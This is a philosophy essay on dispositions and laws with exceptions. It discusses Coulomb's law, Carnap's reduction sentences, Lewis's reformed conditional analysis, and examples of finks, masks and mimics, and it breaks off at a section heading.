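# Dispositions and capacities: reading laws as claims about powers that persist under interference

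## Laws with exceptions and the idea of a disposition

A disposition is a property that consists in how a thing would or could behave. A wine glass is fragile, which means roughly that it would break if it fell. It remains fragile even if it stands on a shelf for a century without breaking. Most scientific laws have exceptions outside ideal conditions, yet scientists still rely on them there. Some philosophers explain this by saying that a law describes a disposition, which a thing can keep even when something else stops it from showing.

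Suppose two small balls each carry an electric charge of one microcoulomb, and their centres are 10 centimetres apart. Coulomb's law gives the force between them as F = kq₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance and k is a constant of about 9 × 10⁹ in SI units. The force is about 0.9 newtons, and it pushes the balls apart because their charges have the same sign. A ten-gram ball that was free to move would initially accelerate about nine times as fast as a falling stone. If both balls are clamped in place, they don't move, even though the charges and the distance are the same.

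### Three readings of one law

If Coulomb's law, applied to motion, is the universal regularity that bodies with like charges always accelerate away from each other, then the clamped balls are a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) lists generalisations from optics, biology and economics that fail in the same way, including the rule that a rise in demand raises prices. It also reports a 1983 complaint by Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, about Snell's law, the textbook rule for how light bends when it passes between transparent media. Taken literally, the rule is false, and physicists know this, because it holds only for media whose optical properties are the same in every direction, and most media are not like that.

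A physicist may answer that Coulomb's law concerns forces and has no exception here. The clamp pushes back with 0.9 newtons, so the total force on each ball is zero and, by Newton's second law, neither ball accelerates. That is correct, but it leaves open what a push of 0.9 newtons is when the ball does not move. The natural answer is that the push would accelerate the ball if nothing opposed it, which describes a disposition.

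A more cautious reading keeps the regularity but adds a hedge: other things being equal, like charges move apart. Philosophers call a law with this hedge a ceteris paribus law, from the Latin for the phrase, which economists have used for centuries. The word "equal" is slightly misleading, because a clamp that stays the same throughout can still stop the balls from moving apart. The hedge therefore has to exclude disturbing factors as well as hold them constant. Cartwright suggested reading it as "other things being right".

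It is hard to say what "right" covers. We could list conditions, such as no clamp, no glue, no third charge nearby and no strong wind, but any such list leaves something out, so the law with the list attached is still false. If we instead write "unless something interferes", the law risks meaning that like charges move apart unless they don't, which is trivially true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Marc Lange with stating this dilemma in 1993 and traces it to Carl Hempel. Some critics conclude that such hedged statements have no clear meaning, cannot be tested and so are not laws. But some hedged claims can be tested. A randomised experiment can test a claim that more of one thing brings more of another, with the rest held equal, because random assignment balances the other factors even when nobody knows what they are. It is much harder to show that a hedged law has content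 when the hedge excludes an open-ended class of disturbances, as it does for the balls.

Cartwright pressed another objection to the hedged reading, and it seems at least as serious. A hedged law covers only undisturbed cases, but the engineer who designs the clamp needs Coulomb's law in a case the hedge excludes, to know that the clamp must withstand 0.9 newtons.

On the third reading, the law ascribes a disposition. Each ball is disposed to move away from a like charge, whether or not it is clamped. John Stuart Mill proposed something close to this in 1836. He argued that a rising balloon is no exception to the law of falling bodies, because the real law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall, and a second law also applies to the balloon. Stated this way, the law no longer needs the hedge. This reading also makes sense of the engineer's practice. She adds the force from the charges to the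 force from the clamp to work out that the balls will stay still and how much strain the clamp must bear.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two objections to this reading. John Earman and John Roberts ask how a tendency can explain what actually happens, given that a stronger tendency may override it. There is a good reply for forces, since physics has a rule for adding them, but it is doubtful that every science has such a rule. Peter Lipton raises the more serious objection that to say *which* disposition a thing has, one must say under what conditions it would show, and those conditions look very much like the ones that the hedge failed to spell out. If "the balls are disposed to move apart" means only that they move apart when nothing interferes, it is as empty as the hedged law. The disposition reading therefore depends on a good account of dispositions.

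### The parts of a disposition

The *stimulus* of a disposition is the condition that triggers it, and the *manifestation* is the behaviour it is a disposition for. For the fragile glass, these could be being struck and breaking. Everyday words for dispositions tend not to specify either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out that the stimulus for "fragile" could also include twisting and shaking, and the manifestation could include splintering or collapsing. Philosophers therefore often use an explicit phrase such as "disposed to break when struck" and leave the meaning of the ordinary word for later.

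Electric charge has many stimuli. A charged ball is disposed to undergo one force at 10 centimetres from a given charge, a quarter of that force at 20 centimetres, and so on for every other distance. Its manifestation could be either the force or the resulting motion. If it is the force, the clamped balls are manifesting their disposition now, but if it is motion, the clamp is preventing the manifestation. Here we count motion as the manifestation, because the clamp blocks motion.

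The *causal basis* of a disposition is the property of the thing that joins with the stimulus to cause the manifestation. For a glass's fragility, it is something about the molecular structure. *Dispositions and Powers* (Friend and Kimpton-Nye, 2023) uses an old example to show why the distinction between a disposition and its causal basis matters for explanation. Saying that a medicine makes people drowsy because it is soporific explains little, since "soporific" just means that it makes people drowsy. Learning that the medicine is an opioid is informative because opioids have further properties, which we can discover, that are responsible for the drowsiness.

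If the balls are negatively charged, the basis of their disposition is a surplus of about six trillion electrons on each. But each electron is also disposed to repel other electrons, and physicists know of no smaller structure inside it that could be the basis of that disposition. At this point some philosophers say that charge is a *power*, a fundamental property whose nature is to dispose its bearer to behave in certain ways. Friend and Kimpton-Nye distinguish powers from dispositions. Nearly everyone grants that a glass is disposed to break, but the claim that the world contains powers is a hypothesis about what makes such statements true, and many philosophers reject it.

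A property is *intrinsic* if every exact duplicate of a thing shares it under the same laws of nature, and *extrinsic* otherwise. A ball's mass is intrinsic, but its being 10 centimetres from another ball is extrinsic, since an exact duplicate could be alone in a drawer. An atom-for-atom copy of one of the clamped balls, lying free on a smooth bench, surely has the disposition to move away from like charges. If that disposition is intrinsic, the clamped original has it too. Anyone who thinks the clamp takes the disposition away must hold that it depends partly on the ball's surroundings.

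### From Carnap's match to the simple conditional analysis

Modern accounts of dispositions began with philosophers who wanted to do without them. In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Rudolf Carnap asked whether a scientific language could define "soluble in water" using only words for what we can observe and elementary logic. The obvious definition is that a thing is soluble if it dissolves whenever it is put into water. In elementary logic, however, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Carnap considered a wooden match that he had burnt up the day before. The match had never been in water and now never could be, so the statement "if the match is in water, it dissolves" is true at any given time. The definition therefore counts the match as soluble. Carnap rejected the definition because wood is not soluble.

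Carnap replaced it with what he called a reduction sentence: if a thing is put into water at some time, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves at that time. Putting the test condition first removes the absurd result, because the sentence now fixes the meaning of "soluble" only for things that are put into water. A sugar lump that dissolves there is soluble, and a pebble that does not dissolve is not. The sentence does not determine whether the burnt match, or a sugar lump that somebody eats dry, is soluble. Further reduction sentences can be added for other tests. Carnap noted that physicists do this when they measure an electric current by the heat it produces or by the deflection of a magnetic needle. Each new test may settle more cases, but things that undergo none of the tests remain undecided.

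Carnap accepted this, but many others could not, because people most need the word for untested cases. For example, they need to judge whether a particular vase is fragile without hitting it.

The word "would" seemed to be missing. A counterfactual conditional is a statement about what would be so if something else were so, and it can be false even though its first part never comes true. The standard account of such statements came later, from David Lewis's work of 1973. Arregui (2025), in *Counterfactuals*, introduces it through Lewis's own first example, that if kangaroos had no tails they would topple over. According to Lewis, this is true if kangaroos topple over in every possible situation in which they have no tails and which otherwise resembles the actual one as closely as their having no tails permits. A situation in which tailless kangaroos get about on crutches is possible but too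 unlike the actual one to count. Similarly, "if I dropped this glass, it would break" concerns situations where the floor is as hard as it actually is, so it can be true even though the glass would survive a fall onto a mattress. If a mattress actually lies underneath, the most similar situations contain the mattress, and the statement is false.

Replacing Carnap's "if … then" with a counterfactual gives the *simple conditional analysis*: a thing is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites explicit versions in Gilbert Ryle (1949), Nelson Goodman (1954) and W. V. Quine (1960). The analysis was appealing after Carnap because it counts the sugar lump that somebody ate dry as soluble, since the lump would have dissolved in water, and the match as not soluble, since it would not have. It also makes dispositions less mysterious.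 Goodman had remarked that they seem "ethereal" beside properties like size and shape, but on this analysis, ascribing a disposition is just making an ordinary claim about what would happen, which one can often check by producing the stimulus. Quine was the least comfortable of the three, since he thought counterfactuals too unruly for strict science. But he allowed, in a remark that Friend and Kimpton-Nye quote, that "in its bumbling way" the conditional conveys what disposition words are for.

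The clamped balls are a problem for the simple conditional analysis. Their stimulus, a like charge 10 centimetres away, is present, so the nearest situation in which it is present is the actual one, where the balls do not move. The analysis therefore implies that they are not disposed to move apart. Either the clamp has removed the disposition or the analysis is wrong. The clamp is a *mask*, an interferer that blocks a disposition's effect. Other kinds of interferer include *finks*, which remove or add the disposition itself, and *mimics*, which produce the effect in a thing that lacks the disposition.

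### Six views and three practical questions

Philosophers have responded to this difficulty with six views of dispositions and laws. Lewis kept the counterfactual but added that the thing must retain its causal basis long enough for the basis and the stimulus to produce the manifestation together. On another view, a glass is fragile if it would break in enough of the relevant situations, or if its potential to break is great enough. Dispositional essentialists hold that some or all fundamental properties are powers by nature, and that Coulomb's law follows from what charge is. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum also believe in powers, but they think a power only tends toward its effect and never guarantees it. Cartwright starts from scientific practice and argues that experiments measure *capacities*, stable powers that a thing carries from one setting to another. Humeans, named after David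 Hume, deny that nature contains necessary connections and regard laws as summaries of what happens.

Much of the dispute among these views is abstract, but they disagree on three practical questions. The first is whether a disposition depends on the thing alone or also on its surroundings, which affects how much anyone can learn by examining the thing in isolation. The second is whether an effect found in one setting will appear in the next, which a government must ask before it copies a programme that worked abroad. The third is whether a safety argument (a structured case, with evidence, that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in a stated use) can rest on a disposition that an intelligent agent can block.

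## How a disposition can be present and not show

The simple conditional analysis is an "if and only if" claim. Its "only if" half implies that a fragile glass would break if struck, and its "if" half implies that anything that would break if struck is fragile. The clamped balls count against the "only if" half. The best-known counterexamples, published between 1992 and 1998, count against both.

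### Finks

C. B. Martin's counterexamples in "Dispositions and Conditionals" (1994) involve an electric wire. Suppose that "live" means "disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it". In the version that Alexander Bird gives in *Antidotes all the way down?* (2004), a live wire runs from a generator, and a device that Martin called an electro-fink cuts the connection as soon as a conductor touches the wire, so no current flows. The wire is live before the touch, because it has a working connection to the generator like any other live wire. But a current would not flow if a conductor touched it, so the "only if" half of the conditional analysis fails.

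The device can also work the other way round. The wire starts out dead, with no connection to the generator. When a conductor touches it, the device makes the connection, the wire becomes live and a current flows. Even while the wire was dead, then, it was true that a current would flow if a conductor touched it, so this time the "if" half fails. Some authors call the device that removes the disposition a "reverse-cycle" fink and others use that phrase for the device that adds it, so "a fink that removes" and "a fink that adds" are safer terms.

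David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) describes a sorcerer who has taken a liking to a fragile glass. He only watches it, resolved that if anything ever strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it no longer fragile. If a hammer hit the glass, the process of breaking would begin, but the spell would change the glass and stop the process before it broke. Yet the glass seems plainly fragile now, since nobody has altered it and it exactly matches the others from its production line.

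Lewis put the protector outside the glass to rule out one defense of the simple analysis. In other cases, a defender could say that we should not call the object disposed to break, because it has a built-in tendency to lose its fragility. The sorcerer's glass has no such tendency, because all of its protection comes from him. The argument assumes that dispositions are intrinsic. Lewis found that assumption more compelling than the simple analysis, but some philosophers reject it.

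### The timing objection

Martin's electro-fink works instantly, and Lewis put the objection to this as a dilemma. If the disposition lasts for even a moment after the stimulus arrives, the object has the disposition while the stimulus is present, so the manifestation should follow and the conditional is true. If the disposition vanishes at the instant the stimulus arrives, the example involves instantaneous causation, which is so unlike the ordinary world that we have little reason to trust our judgements about the case.

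Perhaps the interferer could act before the blow lands, so that nothing has to happen instantaneously. Mark Johnston, in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), imagined an angel who makes a glass cup shatterproof as soon as it begins to fall or a hammer is about to hit it. But Lewis pointed out that the opponent has a reply. To work out what would happen if a hammer struck the cup at noon, we usually keep everything before noon as it actually was and then add the blow. No hammer actually came near the cup that morning, so the angel did nothing and the cup was still fragile at noon. On this reading of the conditional, the cup would break, so the case is not a counterexample.

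Lewis's preferred reply was that a disposition can outlast the arrival of the stimulus without producing the manifestation, because manifestations often take time. Tiny cracks accumulate in a glass before it breaks, and vexation builds up in an irritable man before he loses his temper. If the disposition disappears partway through, the process stops. In Lewis's revision of Martin's example, the electro-fink only has to be quick, so it can be an ordinary circuit breaker, and the manifestation is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone. A person touches the wire, current flows, the breaker opens a fraction of a second later, and the person lives. The wire was disposed to electrocute anyone who touched it, even though it would not have done so.

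This seems to settle the matter for any disposition that works through a process. Lewis noted that the wire's disposition to *begin* conducting is not finkish, since it shows every time. Whether the breaker is a fink therefore depends on which manifestation we mean. The reply does not help with a disposition whose manifestation takes no time, and Bird argues that the most basic physical properties may be like that.

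Something close to a fink also occurs in nature. Johnston describes rhodopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in the retina, which is crimson in near darkness. Light bright enough to see it well bleaches it to yellow and then makes it transparent. We know it is crimson in the dark only because people can look at it in light too dim to bleach it.

### Masks

Johnston also described a fragile glass cup with packing inside. Without packing, the cup would break in three stages: a few molecular bonds give way, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds give way and it shatters. The packing prevents the deformation, so a hammer blow breaks a few bonds but doesn't shatter the cup. The glass is still just as brittle, and the cup would shatter if someone took the packing out and hit it again. The "only if" half fails here, as it does with a fink that removes the disposition, but this time the disposition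 never goes away.

Masks also threaten Lewis's repaired 1997 analysis, in which the object keeps its causal basis while the stimulus acts. The packed cup keeps its causal basis throughout and still doesn't break. Bird's "Dispositions and Antidotes" (1998) pressed this point with several examples, including one that Markus Schrenk recounts in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* (2010). A pile of uranium above critical mass is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction. If its radioactivity rises, a safety mechanism lowers boron rods into the pile. The boron absorbs the neutrons that would keep the reaction going, which prevents the catastrophe without changing the uranium itself. Bird called this kind of interferer an antidote, after the substances that stop a poison from killing but don't alter the poison. Schrenk quotes Bird's general lesson: "A causal chain can always be interfered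 with."

Bird later explained the difference between finks and masks by distinguishing two requirements for a manifestation, a causal basis in the object and suitable conditions around it. A fink that removes a disposition does so by taking away its causal basis, whereas a mask spoils the conditions. This also explains why their timing differs. The fink has to act after the stimulus arrives and before the manifestation is complete, but a mask can be in place long beforehand, as when someone takes an antidote before swallowing poison or a cup sits in its packing for years.

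### Two people who survive the same poison

An example in Richard Corry's *Can Dispositional Essences Ground the Laws of Nature?* (2010) separates finks from masks especially well. Botulinum toxin kills at a dose of about one nanogram per kilogram of body weight, so a tablet containing 100 milligrams holds more than a million lethal doses for an adult. Winifred and Thor each swallow such a tablet and survive. Winifred first injects herself with antibodies, which bind to the toxin and mark it for her immune system to destroy. Thor first injects himself with microscopic machines, which leave the toxin alone and repair the damage as fast as the toxin does it.

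When Winifred swallows the tablet, her antibodies destroy the toxin and so remove its power to kill. They are therefore a fink. Thor's machines are a mask, because the toxin inside him is as deadly as ever and the machines only keep the damage from killing him. Someone who knew only that both had survived could not tell the cases apart. But if both treatments stopped working an hour later, with toxin still in Thor's body, he would be in great danger and Winifred would not.

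Some cases are harder to classify as finks or masks. Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, begin with two clear ones. A sprinkler that douses an overheated hearth fire is a fink, while steel plates that drop around the fire and contain it are a mask. They then consider firefighters who spray a building after someone has lit a fire in the lobby. Soaking the building removes its disposition to burn down and also interferes with the spread of the flames. Handfield and Bird are content to say that the firefighters can be both a fink and a mask.

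The classification also depends on what we count as the object, as Handfield and Bird show by returning to the uranium pile. If the object is the uranium alone, it keeps its disposition to melt down, and the rods are a mask. If the object is the uranium together with the raised rods, lowering the rods rearranges the object and removes its disposition, so the safety mechanism is a fink. If the object includes the mechanism too, they hold that it was never disposed to melt down, which raises the question of whether a thing can contain its own masks. An engineer who says whether "the reactor" is disposed to melt down therefore has to specify which parts she means.

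### Mimics

The standard example of a mimic is Lewis's Hater of Styrofoam, which he credited, more or less, to Daniel Nolan. A styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. The Hater cannot bear the sound, and whenever he hears it he comes and tears the dish apart. So while he is within earshot, the dish would end up broken if struck. On the simple analysis, it is therefore disposed to break when struck, but most people would say that it isn't fragile, so the "if" half of the analysis fails.

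A fink that adds a disposition is a counterexample to the same half of the conditional analysis, but it actually gives the object the disposition. Martin's dead wire really has become live when the current flows through it, whereas the styrofoam never becomes fragile, even while the Hater is tearing it up. A mimic doesn't have to be a person. Handfield and Bird attach a grenade with a sensitive detonator to an iron cooking pot, which would then break if struck.

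Johnston noticed that this kind of interference can affect even a thing that has the disposition. Suppose that a cup is fragile, but an angel will smash it if anything strikes it, by a means unrelated to its fragility. The simple analysis gives the right answer about this cup, since it is fragile and would break if struck. But its fragility would not explain the breaking. An analysis can therefore match dispositions with conditionals correctly and still leave out what a disposition contributes.

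Lewis did not think we could learn anything about dispositions in general from the Hater. In his view, "fragile" concerns breaking by a certain direct and standard process, and the dish would not break in that way. He contrasted it with HIV, which (in his slightly simplified account) weakens the defences against other infections, which then kill, rather than itself attacking the processes that keep a person alive. This route is as indirect as the Hater's, yet everyone calls the virus lethal. Lewis seems right at least that an indirect route does not by itself make something a mimic. It also depends on which routes the particular disposition word allows, and "lethal" allows more than "fragile" does.

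### What makes something a mask

So far a mask has been something that leaves a disposition in place and blocks its manifestation. That is good enough for packing that always works, but most packing sometimes fails. Gus Turyn, in *On dispositional masks* (2021), sets six problems that a more exact definition has to solve:

- Actuality: bubble wrap masks the fragility of a glass even if nobody ever drops the glass, so the definition cannot rely only on what actually happens.
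- Probability: when a fair coin lands heads, nothing has masked its disposition to land tails.
- Degree: a lid on a cup of tea keeps in most of the heat but not all of it, and wrapping may turn a shattering into a chip.
- Possession: a rubber ball in bubble wrap does not break when it falls, but it has no fragility to mask.
- Finkishness: the definition must not count finks as masks.
- Simultaneous interference: a mask can be present alongside another interferer. A novice sorcerer who doubts his own spell might pack the glass in bubble wrap, drop it, and then cast the spell successfully after all.

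Turyn argues that earlier accounts each fail at least one of these tests. Michael Fara's 2008 account of abilities, as Turyn adapts it to objects, implies that a disposition is masked whenever an object has it and meets the stimulus in the right circumstances, but does not show it. If a certain kind of glass breaks in 90 of every 100 falls onto a kitchen floor, the account implies that something masked the fragility of the ten survivors, although they survived by chance. It also implies that nothing masks the fragility of a wrapped glass that stays in the cupboard. Alexander Gebharter and Florian Fischer proposed in 2019 that a mask cancels the stimulus's influence on the manifestation. Turyn objects that a mask may only weaken that influence, and that their account treats finks as a kind of mask.

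Turyn's own definition of masking compares sets of cases. An interferer masks an object's disposition at a given time if three conditions hold. First, the interferer is present at that time. Second, if the object were exposed to the stimulus then, and the interferer remained present and the object retained the property that underlies the disposition for long enough, the object would show the manifestation less than it would without the interferer. Third, the interferer helps to cause this reduction. "Less" can mean in a smaller proportion of test cases or to a smaller degree. A test case is any case in which the object is exposed to the stimulus in the circumstances under discussion.

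Suppose we drop 100 of the glasses unwrapped and 90 break, then drop 100 exact copies in bubble wrap and only 10 break. The wrap is a mask because it reduces breakage, and it masks the fragility of all 100 wrapped glasses, including the 10 that broke. The 10 unwrapped survivors survived without a mask. The wrap accounts for a net gain of 80 survivors, but we cannot tell from the counts which of the 90 wrapped survivors owe their survival to it. If the wrap instead left the number of breakages at 90 but turned shattering into chipping, it would still be a mask because it reduced the degree of damage.

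The same comparison works for the rest of Turyn's list. Rubber balls break in none of 100 falls with or without the wrap, so the wrap masks nothing. Lewis's sorcerer is not a mask, because his spell works by changing the glass, and the definition covers only cases where the glass keeps the structure that makes it fragile. The novice's wrapping masks the fragility of his glass until he casts the spell, which removes the fragility.

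A case from Bird's 1998 paper is less straightforward. If a glass ever falls, a sorcerer will send a shock wave through it that exactly counteracts the impact. The glass seems to have some protection even before it falls, but there is no shock wave yet to act as a mask. Turyn's solution is that the sorcerer's presence is the mask, since he makes glasses near him break less often.

One weakness of the definition is that it depends heavily on which conditions we compare. If a rubber mat by the sink cuts breakage from 90 falls in 100 to 40, then by this definition the mat masks fragility too. We could reply that mats belong to ordinary kitchen conditions, but then the 90 must be an average over kitchens with and without mats, and someone must decide how many of each to include. Turyn accepts that claims about dispositions can leave such details open. That fits everyday speech, but it means two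 people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the mat is a mask.

Turyn also suggests using the definition of a mask to repair the conditional analysis, so that a thing is disposed to M when C if it would M when C in the absence of masks. This looks circular, because the definition mentions the property in virtue of which the thing is disposed to M. The definition is more convincing as an account of masks for people who already have some account of dispositions.

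In *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (2026), Turyn adds that masks and mimics can occur together. The Hater of Styrofoam hears a glass in styrofoam packaging hit the floor and stamps on the package, destroying it and the glass. The packaging masked the glass's fragility, but the Hater broke the glass anyway, so a broken glass is poor evidence that its packaging was useless.

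### Interferers that watch and respond

Several of these interferers are agents. Lewis's sorcerer and the Hater of Styrofoam wait for the stimulus and then act, while the angel who makes a cup shatterproof acts just before the blow lands. The circuit breaker, the sprinkler and the mechanism that lowers the boron rods are safety devices that work in much the same way, but use a sensor. Packing, by contrast, protects a cup without detecting anything.

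This matters when testing what an object is disposed to do. A tester who suspects that packing is protecting a cup can remove the packing and hit the cup. The sorcerer's glass looks exactly like its unprotected neighbours, so a tester can't detect him by examining it, and the obvious test, hitting the glass, makes him intervene. Repeating the test gives the same misleading result as long as he keeps watching. Unlike a circuit breaker, he may also notice when the tester tries to find and remove him, which has to happen before the test can work.

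Turyn's treatment of the shock wave also applies to the uranium pile. The working safety mechanism masks the uranium's disposition to melt down even while the rods are still raised, which is why the operators can rely on the mechanism before anything goes wrong. The mechanism also has a disposition to lower the rods when radioactivity rises, and a saboteur who jams the rods masks that disposition.

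## The view that a disposition is a fact about what would happen

Finks, masks and mimics show that a fragile glass might not break if struck, and that a sturdy object might, but these cases are exceptions. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis agreed that finks refute the simple conditional analysis but still accepted it as a rough generalisation, because most fragile things do break when struck. If a disposition is a fact about what would happen, this pattern is easy to explain, and we don't need to treat fragility as a basic feature of the world. Several philosophers have therefore tried to repair the conditional instead of abandoning it.

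Lewis separated two steps in the strongest form of the view. The first is to translate an everyday word such as "fragile" into a phrase that names a stimulus and a response, such as "disposed to break when struck". The second is to explain that phrase with a conditional. If a counterexample shows only that we chose the wrong stimulus for "poison", we can correct our definition of that word and keep the conditional. Much of the argument about masks is over whether they are counterexamples of this kind.

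### Why "other things being equal" does not help

The quickest repair is to say that a glass is fragile if, other things being equal, it would break if struck. Martin warned in 1994 that this is circular. In the case of the sorcerer's glass, "other things being equal" has to mean that the glass stays disposed to break when the hammer hits it. The repaired analysis then says that a glass is disposed to break if it would break when struck while still disposed to break, which doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know what a disposition is.

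Lewis therefore looked for something to hold fixed that he could describe without mentioning dispositions. He considered the whole intrinsic character of the glass, but holding all of that fixed would stop the glass from breaking when a hammer hit it, because there could be no shock waves, deformation or cracks.

### Lewis's reformed analysis, clause by clause

Lewis's solution was to hold only the causal basis fixed. He assumed that the dispositions he was analysing all have one, and he reached his definition by correcting a series of simpler versions. Suppose that the basis of a glass's fragility is a certain molecular structure, B.

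The glass must have B before anything hits it, and B must be intrinsic. Lewis defended the second requirement with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who has a very big brother. Anyone who bothers Willie comes to harm because of this brother. If the extrinsic property of having such a brother could be a causal basis, Willie himself would have the disposition that protects him, but Lewis thought it plainly belonged to the brother. He accepted the surprising consequence that electrons would not be disposed to repel one another if negative charge turned out to involve the state of some surrounding medium.

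The sorcerer's glass would lose B if a hammer hit it, so Lewis's conditional is about what would happen if a hammer hit it *and* it kept B for as long as breaking takes. The glass would not in fact keep B, but we often use counterfactuals with extra suppositions. It can be true both that Ann would take her umbrella and stay dry if it rained tomorrow, and that she would get wet if it rained and she left the umbrella at home. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, defends the clause against the charge that it is an arbitrary patch. A causal basis can help to cause the response only if the object still has it when the stimulus arrives.

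This clause deals with finks that remove a disposition, but not with finks that add one. Suppose a sorcerer would make a sturdy green plastic cup brittle as soon as anything struck it. If B is the cup's colour, the definition so far counts the cup as fragile, because it would break if it were struck and stayed green. Lewis therefore required that the blow and B together *cause* the breaking, which rules out the colour. The requirement also rules out trick properties, such as being either unstruck or breaking. A cup that has this property while being struck must, as a matter of logic, be breaking, but the property does not cause the breaking.

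Lewis credits Martin with pointing out one more gap. Suppose that cups of a certain kind break when struck only if they have both a particular structure and thin walls. One of them has the structure but thick walls, so it is sturdy. If anything struck it, a fink would instantly thin its walls, and it would break. The structure would be one of the causes, so the definition still wrongly counts the cup as fragile. Lewis's final amendment requires the blow and B together to be an "x-complete" cause of the response, where x is the object. B must include every intrinsic property of the object that helps to cause the response, although the cause can leave out things outside the object. The structure alone does not meet this condition because the thin walls also help to cause the breaking.

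Lewis called his finished analysis "an unlovely mouthful". On this analysis, an object x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, for some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of r.

Lewis was surprised but not troubled that his view allows a glass to be disposed both to break and not to break when struck. The glass could have one property that would make it break when struck and another that would make it lose the first property when struck. Only the disposition not to break would ever show.

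The sorcerer's glass is an easy case for this analysis. The glass has its molecular structure now, and if it kept that structure through a blow, the structure and the blow would cause it to break. The analysis therefore counts it as disposed to break, as Lewis wanted. But masks defeat the analysis because they leave the causal basis in place. The analysis implies that Johnston's packed cup is not disposed to break when struck, and that the clamped balls are not disposed to move apart.

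Mimics are also a problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The styrofoam dish's structure is one of the causes of its destruction, because that structure produces the sound that brings the Hater. The analysis therefore seems to count the dish as disposed to break when struck.

### Getting specific

Lewis replied to masks by specifying the stimulus more fully, a strategy philosophers call "getting specific". He thought that "a substance disposed to cause death if ingested" was only a rough definition of a poison, and that we should really say "if ingested without its antidote". A poison that fails to kill someone who has taken the antidote is then no exception, because its full stimulus never occurred. Similarly, the packed cup is disposed to break when struck without packing. Lewis allowed that the choice between this strategy and talk of masks might be only a matter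 of book-keeping, but he thought even people who talk of masks should agree that a poison also has the more specific disposition.

Sungho Choi argued in *The Simple vs. Reformed Conditional Analysis of Dispositions* (2006) that this reply undermines Lewis's reason for offering a new analysis. He points out that if Lewis can write the absence of antidotes into a stimulus, a defender of the simple analysis can write in the absence of finks. A fragile thing is then one disposed to break when struck with no finks, masks or mimics present. The sorcerer's glass would break if struck with no sorcerer present, so it is fragile, while the styrofoam dish would not break if struck with the Hater away, so it is not fragile. The simple conditional gives the right answer in each case without mentioning a causal basis, and it treats all the counterexamples the same way, whereas Lewis needed a different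 device for each.

Choi and Lars Gundersen make the stronger claim that the counterexamples never refuted the simple analysis. They hold that the packed cup is not disposed to break when struck, as the simple analysis implies, and that people who think it is are confusing that disposition with its disposition to break when struck without packing. Gundersen argued in 2002 that a conditional about what would happen needs to hold only in standard or sufficiently nearby environments, but he admitted that it is hard to say which environments those are.

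This view has some plausibility, since someone loading a van could sensibly say that a well-packed glass is fragile but won't break if she drops it. Similarly, Hájek, in *Minkish dispositions*, thinks that the sorcerer's glass is fragile but is not disposed to break when struck, because it is disposed to turn sturdy under the sorcerer's spell. He thinks the mistake was to treat "fragile" and "disposed to break when struck" as equivalent. This saves the simple analysis from finks, but it leaves the ordinary word "fragile" unexplained.

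### Arsenic, dimercaprol and the snake

Bird raised a more direct problem for getting specific. Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic, so getting specific about arsenic means saying that it is disposed to kill people who swallow it and don't take dimercaprol beforehand or soon after. But "poisonous" covers many substances that kill in different ways, so a general definition has to exclude the antidotes to all of them. Under that definition, a poison is something disposed to kill people who take it without taking any antidote to any poison.

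Suppose that a man takes a large dose of dimercaprol and then a cobra bites him. Dimercaprol has no effect on nerve poisons, and he dies. The obvious explanation is that the venom was poisonous. The venom still has the disposition as redefined, but that disposition cannot explain the death, because the man had taken an antidote to some poison and so the stimulus never occurred.

We could reply that being poisonous is not a single disposition. Bird considers David Armstrong's view that each underlying mechanism gives a distinct disposition, so a nerve poison and a kidney poison have different ones. Lewis's wording also helps, because he wrote "*its* antidote", and dimercaprol is not an antidote to cobra venom. These replies seem to answer the snake example, but Bird also argues that even a single poison may be stoppable in too many ways for anyone to identify them all, and that finding them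 requires knowing how the poison works at a deeper level. People knew that arsenic was poisonous centuries before anyone made dimercaprol, so it is hard to believe that dimercaprol was part of what they meant by "poisonous".

We can't replace the list with "its antidote" either if we want to define dispositions without presupposing them, because an antidote to arsenic is whatever stops arsenic from exercising its power to kill. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* raises this objection against Choi, who concedes that it is hard to specify what the stimulus should exclude. Either the list remains incomplete or it amounts to "nothing prevents the thing from showing its fragility", which just moves Martin's circle from the conditional into the definition of "fragile". The paper raises the same objection to Gundersen's standard environments. Choi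 may still be right about which dispositions the packed cup has, but his defence does not explain dispositions to anyone who lacks the idea, and the promise of such an explanation was the main attraction of the conditional view.

### Lewis's two uses of duplicates

Getting specific is also hard to reconcile with Lewis's own argument against the simple analysis. That argument relied on the principle that dispositions are intrinsic, so that the sorcerer's glass must be disposed to break if its unprotected duplicates are. The packed cup has unpacked duplicates, and they are surely disposed to break when struck. By the same reasoning, so is the packed cup, which means Lewis's reformed analysis gives the wrong answer about it. If Lewis instead says that the packed cup is disposed to break only when struck *without packing*, he gives up the principle he used against the simple analysis.

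He could say that neither cup is disposed to break when struck and that both have only the more specific disposition, so the duplicates would match. But he would then have to withdraw the starting premise of his argument about the sorcerer, that an ordinary unprotected glass is disposed to break if struck.

Choi similarly argued in *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) that getting specific can save the conditional analysis from Bird's antidotes, unless we also assume that dispositions are intrinsic. He later argued in *The Conditional Analysis of Dispositions and the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis* that intrinsicness, properly understood, threatens neither the simple analysis nor Lewis's. Whether dispositions are intrinsic is a separate dispute, but Lewis cannot consistently rely on their intrinsicness for finks and set it aside for masks.

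### Contessa's definition of interference

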